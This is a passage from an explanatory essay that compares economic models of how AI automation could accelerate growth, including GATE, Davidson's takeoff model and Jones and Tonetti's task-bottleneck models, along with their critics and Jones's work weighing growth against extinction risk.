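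In GATE, an imaginary planner who knows the future chooses how much to consume, how much to invest in ordinary capital, and how much to spend on chips and research. The planner maximizes the welfare of a typical household, discounting the future at 5% a year. This answers half of Benzell's criticism by letting the saving rate change. But because the model has only one typical household, automation can't reduce investment by moving income from young savers to old spenders.

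Trammell and Korinek doubt that a fall in saving could prevent an explosion. When machines can build ever better machines, the return on capital keeps rising. Under the usual assumptions about preferences, investors then choose consumption that grows faster and faster, which requires them to keep investing enough, unless people become less and less willing, without limit, to postpone consumption as they get richer. Trammell and Korinek add that people who live mainly on wages currently save less than those who live mainly on capital, so a shift of income toward capital could raise saving.

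In GATE's default simulation, Potlogea and Ho report, the optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. Epoch AI's documentation puts actual spending on computing hardware at about $200 billion a year. The model's planner invests so much to bring forward full automation, which would be worth much of the $50 trillion a year that the world pays its workers. Potlogea and Ho treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little, while granting that investors may see something the model leaves out. The gap is at least as much a reason to distrust the model. Reducing the returns to research, to reflect that firms don't capture all the benefits, barely changes the figure. If investors see a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, investment is still 15% of world output.

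This problem carries over to the growth results. Under the model's default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of them. Epoch AI says these results follow from the model's assumptions and are not its own forecasts, and that the general pattern is more useful than the numbers.

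Erdil and colleagues list many other limitations. GATE leaves out data shortages, competition between AI companies and new tasks for people. It also treats physical work like any other, although AI would need robots to do it. Some omissions instead make the model understate growth, especially the lack of technical progress outside AI.

### Making tasks harder to substitute

The lower ρ is, the less automation raises output while some essential tasks still need people. The table applies Davidson's expression for unlimited AI workers to several values of ρ, including GATE's default and the lowest value GATE allows, −5.

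| ρ | σ | 20% of tasks automated | 50% automated | 75% automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (Davidson) | 0.67 | 2.0 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| −0.65 (GATE) | 0.61 | 1.8 times | 5.8 times | 34 times |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.6 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| −5 | 0.17 | 1.3 times | 2.3 times | 5.3 times |

These are the largest possible increases in T, the combined output of all labor tasks, if displaced workers can move freely to the remaining tasks. If they can't, automating half the tasks at GATE's default substitution parameter can multiply T by at most 2.9, rather than 5.8.

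In both models, the effect on the final results is smaller than the table might suggest. Davidson ranks the strength of research bottlenecks only sixth among the parameters that matter for takeoff speed, far behind the computation needed for AGI and the gap between 20% and 100% automation. A rough calculation helps explain why. Suppose AI progress is proportional to research output, and each step forward automates an equal share of research tasks. If automation multiplies research output by 1/(1−b), the lowest possible gain when AI keeps pace, going from no automation to full automation takes half as long as it would without AI's help. If automation multiplies output by 1/(1−b)³, it takes a quarter as long. Even the most severe bottleneck therefore only doubles the length of takeoff in this calculation. The calculation ignores diminishing returns, but in Davidson's simulations automation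 makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast, which falls between the two cases.

Potlogea and Ho find that growth in GATE usually still accelerates greatly within the first five years when bottlenecks are much stricter. They also ran a version in which returns to research are lower, investors are uncertain and displaced workers can't change tasks. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and became explosive around full automation.

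Growth depends heavily on the speed of automation. If AI goes from automating 10% of tasks to 50% in five years, with unlimited digital workers and a fixed stock of ordinary capital, GATE's production function gives growth of about 21% a year at the default ρ and about 10% with ρ at −5. If the same automation takes 20 years, growth is 5% a year at the default ρ and 2% with ρ at −5.

The other reason is that both models assume enough computing power will automate every task, so no bottleneck is permanent. On the 2017 paper's steady path, by contrast, people always have some essential tasks left to do. If AI could never do the last fifth of tasks, T could rise at most 59-fold with GATE's default ρ, and only sevenfold with ρ at −5. GATE's results hold when substitution is harder, but this is weak evidence about an economy in which some tasks are never automated.

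The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, doesn't use an economy-wide task model. Its April 2025 takeoff forecast divides progress in AI research into milestones, starting with a superhuman coder. For each step, it estimates how long people would need on their own and how much AI would speed them up. The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, includes gradual automation only within AI research, where it treats coding labor and computing power for experiments as imperfect substitutes, so a shortage of either can slow progress. According to its documentation, the model omits the automation of chip research, chip production and the general economy.

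## How long bottlenecks hold growth back: Charles Jones's later work and its critics

Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones have each tried to use American data to construct a record of how quickly machines took over tasks in the past, which neither Davidson's model nor GATE uses. Charles Jones concludes that bottlenecks could delay most of the gains from AI for decades.

In the 2017 model, a machine that takes over a task never gets better at it. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, let machines improve at different rates for different tasks. Automation and better machines have opposite effects on capital's share of income. When these effects balance, growth is steady even though all technical progress takes place in machines. The model also helps explain why computing has had so little effect on total output.

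Jones and Liu used industry data to estimate how many tasks machines were doing, assuming that productivity grew only through automation and better machines. By their estimate, machines in manufacturing had barely improved at the average task since 1960, so nearly all the productivity gains came from automating more tasks.

### Measuring past automation

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti, builds on both the 2017 paper and Jones and Liu. It allows for more sources of growth by letting people, machines and everything else improve separately. The paper is still a draft, and its numbers have changed with each version. The numbers below come from the March 29, 2026 version, except where another date appears.

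In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself gains nothing. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and people improve slowly or not at all. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is therefore

baseline growth + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people),

where baseline growth is the improvement of people at their tasks plus everything unrelated to automation, such as better products.

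To separate the two terms, Jones and Tonetti needed the automation rate, which is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. No such series existed, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to build one. For each sector, the tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already needed doing in 1950. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at dates about ten years apart. For American private business, the estimate of b rose from 0.33 in 1950 to 0.55 in 1975, 0.72 in 2000 and 0.81 in 2023, which implies an automation rate of about 1.7% a year.

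The effective productivity of labor (C in the 2017 paper) grew by 2.3% a year. Automation contributes the automation rate divided by 1−σ, or 2.4% with their σ of 0.3, which leaves about −0.1% for baseline growth. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, so the rest must come from machines improving faster than people. With an average capital share of 35%, the difference must have been about 3.6 percentage points a year.

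Strictly, these figures are bounds, and they assume that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labor as the average task people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people, such as long calculations, tends to be easy for machines.

They then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950 while machines improved as they actually did. Work done by machines would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero. Progress in machines would have added almost nothing to total output, and at least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Stopping automation in 1987 would have eliminated about half of later TFP growth in retail and software, and 57% in motor vehicles.

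The 87% falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that TFP had shrunk. It depends even more on ChatGPT's estimates of the automation rate. If the true rate was half as high, machines may have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and nearly all TFP growth could have come from something other than automation. In January, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the key "weak link" in their results.

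Their estimate of automation's share of past growth has also changed. In January, when their slides used a σ of 0.5, they attributed "essentially all" TFP growth since 1950 to automation. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their February seminar, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half". Their rapidly improving machines are also hard to reconcile with the nearly flat series that Jones and Liu found for manufacturing. The data support a large role for automation much better than any particular percentage.

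Most estimates of how easily capital substitutes for labor lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as an upper limit on σ, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labor look more interchangeable than the tasks are. If they are right, GATE's 0.61 is probably too high. They also point out that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power grew enormously, as would happen with σ below 1. But this evidence is about computers as tools, and an AI that replaces an office worker may be different.

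### What infinitely productive machines would add

Suppose AI became infinitely productive at some group of tasks. The task formula from the 2017 paper makes Y^ρ a sum with one part for these tasks and one for all the others. In competitive markets, each part's fraction of the sum equals the share of GDP that pays for those tasks. Call the first share s. Because ρ is negative, unlimited output of the first group makes its part zero, so

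(new Y)^ρ = (1−s)·(old Y)^ρ,

and output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Share of GDP (s) | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 100 |

Free and unlimited software would make the economy about 2% richer if σ is 1/2, and less than 1% richer if σ is 0.3. For all cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti use a third of GDP, which is about half of what workers earn. The formula gives a gain of 19% at their σ, though they report it as 18%. Benjamin Jones and Davidson's disagreement over automating half of all tasks was about which column of this table to use.

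Charles Jones gives similar examples in an essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. The journal's managing editor discusses them in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). In one example, replacing half of the economy's inputs adds 19% to GDP, which matches a σ of 0.2.

The formula holds everything else fixed, including what displaced workers do. If AI took over all cognitive work and everyone it displaced could do the remaining human work equally well, the labor available for that work would double. At σ = 0.3, output would then rise by about 48% rather than 19%. Retraining takes time, so the actual increase would fall between the two, but over a few decades the larger figure is the better guide.

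The formula also leaves out research, which Benjamin Jones addresses in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). As Charles Jones and Tonetti describe it, that paper also uses cost shares and suggests that bottlenecks may limit growth even when AI automates research. Suppose AI became infinitely good at tasks that make up half the cost of research. With σ at 1/2, research output would double. If φ is −2, a permanent doubling would eventually leave technology only about 26% better than it would have been without AI's improvement, before counting any boost that better technology gives to further research.

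### Two simulated futures

To look further ahead, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which automation leads to more automation. Part of output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Jones and Tonetti set φ at −2 and run the model twice. In the first run, machine productivity grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity, the gap estimated for private business. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points.

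In Jones and Tonetti's projections, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if historical trends continue. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. They try three assumptions about the hardest tasks: machines eventually do all of them, people always keep 3%, or the human share shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. The three resulting paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years.

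If the economy behaves like computing, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential task always requires people. In May 2026, Jones presented newer results in a talk, with growth of 13% in 2040 in the computing case. In the other case, income in 2060 was 15% above the old trend.

Whether growth explodes when the human fraction of tasks shrinks toward zero depends on a number they call Φ, which plays the same role as the explosion condition in the 2017 paper. It is roughly

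(improvement of people + automation rate/(1−σ)) / growth of output,

and growth explodes if it is above 1. The computer case gives about 2. The historical case gives 0.95, which is not an explosion but leads in the very long run to growth of 19% a year.

This result is fragile. The rough formula gives a Φ of about 1.3 if σ is 0.5, and Φ exceeded 1 in the January version's historical case. With the other March assumptions unchanged, raising the long-run capital share from 36% to 38% would push Φ above 1. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about whether growth eventually explodes. The slow start is much more robust, at least if automation begins at its historical pace.

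### The case for a faster transition

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later worked on GATE, reviewed the arguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They gave three reasons why AI able to replace workers broadly could raise growth about tenfold. Two resemble Davidson's: AI workers can multiply as output grows, and they can do so quickly. The third, which bears on bottlenecks, is that even a limited gain means very fast growth if it arrives in a short time. In the last row of the table, output rises 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3. If that rise took ten years, growth would average about 10% a year. At σ = 0.5, it would average 26%.

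Erdil and Besiroglu also examined nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted.

Much therefore depends on the pace of automation, and critics say Jones and Tonetti assume a slow one. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, argues that AI became general-purpose about a decade ago, when learning began to transfer from one task to another. The data, which end between 2017 and 2023, would barely show this. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general labor around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. On this view, once people are no longer the weak link, σ between human and machine tasks stops mattering, and energy or something else limits growth.

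Jones and Tonetti's answer is the computer case, which they describe as one of two extremes. Jones called it "Moore's Law Everywhere" in his May talk, but it is less extreme than that name suggests. In the March calibration, machines gain 9.5 percentage points a year on people, so their advantage doubles about every seven years, whereas under Moore's law the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two. The blogger says that if he put his own assumptions into Jones's model, he would get his own forecast. For full automation that is plausible, provided that investment supplies enough robots, so the dispute is more about robotics than economics.

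Among experts in general, by contrast, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that forecasts differ mainly because experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

Other objections concern the model's structure. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. A single stock also rules out AI that improves itself faster than other technology improves. And φ, which is based on a century of human research, may change if AI can search and combine earlier work far better than people can.

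Jones and Tonetti do not directly answer the point about directed research. It seems to me the most serious of these objections, because no fixed pattern estimated from the past can show how hard firms would work on the last few human tasks once those tasks held back everything else.

 

Jones and Tonetti have an answer to the claim that firms can reorganize work around a bottleneck. Their model has a fixed list of tasks but allows the way each task is done to change. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. In the model, each new method is an increase in productivity at the same task. The model also covers tasks that are dropped, as when farmers sow without tilling, because a task that nobody needs to do is no longer a constraint. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which new products bring new tasks, and they say it gave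 many of the same predictions.

Coey also objects that people and machines often do a task together, whereas in the model one or the other does it alone. If AI makes a nurse or an electrician faster at the tasks that hold output back, the bottleneck eases before anyone automates them. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their tasks by only 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection to fit the low baseline growth in their data.

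### What American data can show

In the computer case, income per person is already growing 4.2% a year in 2020, about twice its long-run average, and growth rises from there. Growth that stayed near 2% through the 2020s would count against this case, but not against critics who expect growth to accelerate when capable robots arrive around 2030.

In the private-business data that Jones and Tonetti use, workers' share of income fell from 67% in 2000 to 58% in 2023, as it would if automation had sped up. But they estimate that automation slowed slightly after 2000, so something else may have contributed. Higher monopoly profits, which they rule out by assuming competitive markets, would also lower labor's share. The data also can't show whether some tasks will always need people, because the simulated paths look alike for decades either way.

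### Slow benefits and fast harms

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may make AI more dangerous even as they delay its benefits. Faster growth requires improving nearly every link in the chain, but breaking a single one can do enormous damage. For example, someone could use an AI that excels at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

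Jones has weighed growth against the risk of human extinction in two other papers. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he assumes faster growth instead of deriving it from the task model, but he also considers infinite consumption, the outcome of a Type II explosion. Even infinite consumption justifies only a limited risk of extinction if wellbeing has an upper bound. Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, and doubling consumption makes an extra dollar worth a quarter as much. Infinite consumption would then raise wellbeing by a sixth, which would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

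The argument of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), as Jones summarized it in his May talk, does not depend on explosive growth. American policymakers typically value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year. This calculation leaves out how well the spending would work, but Jones thinks $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of American GDP, is easy to justify.
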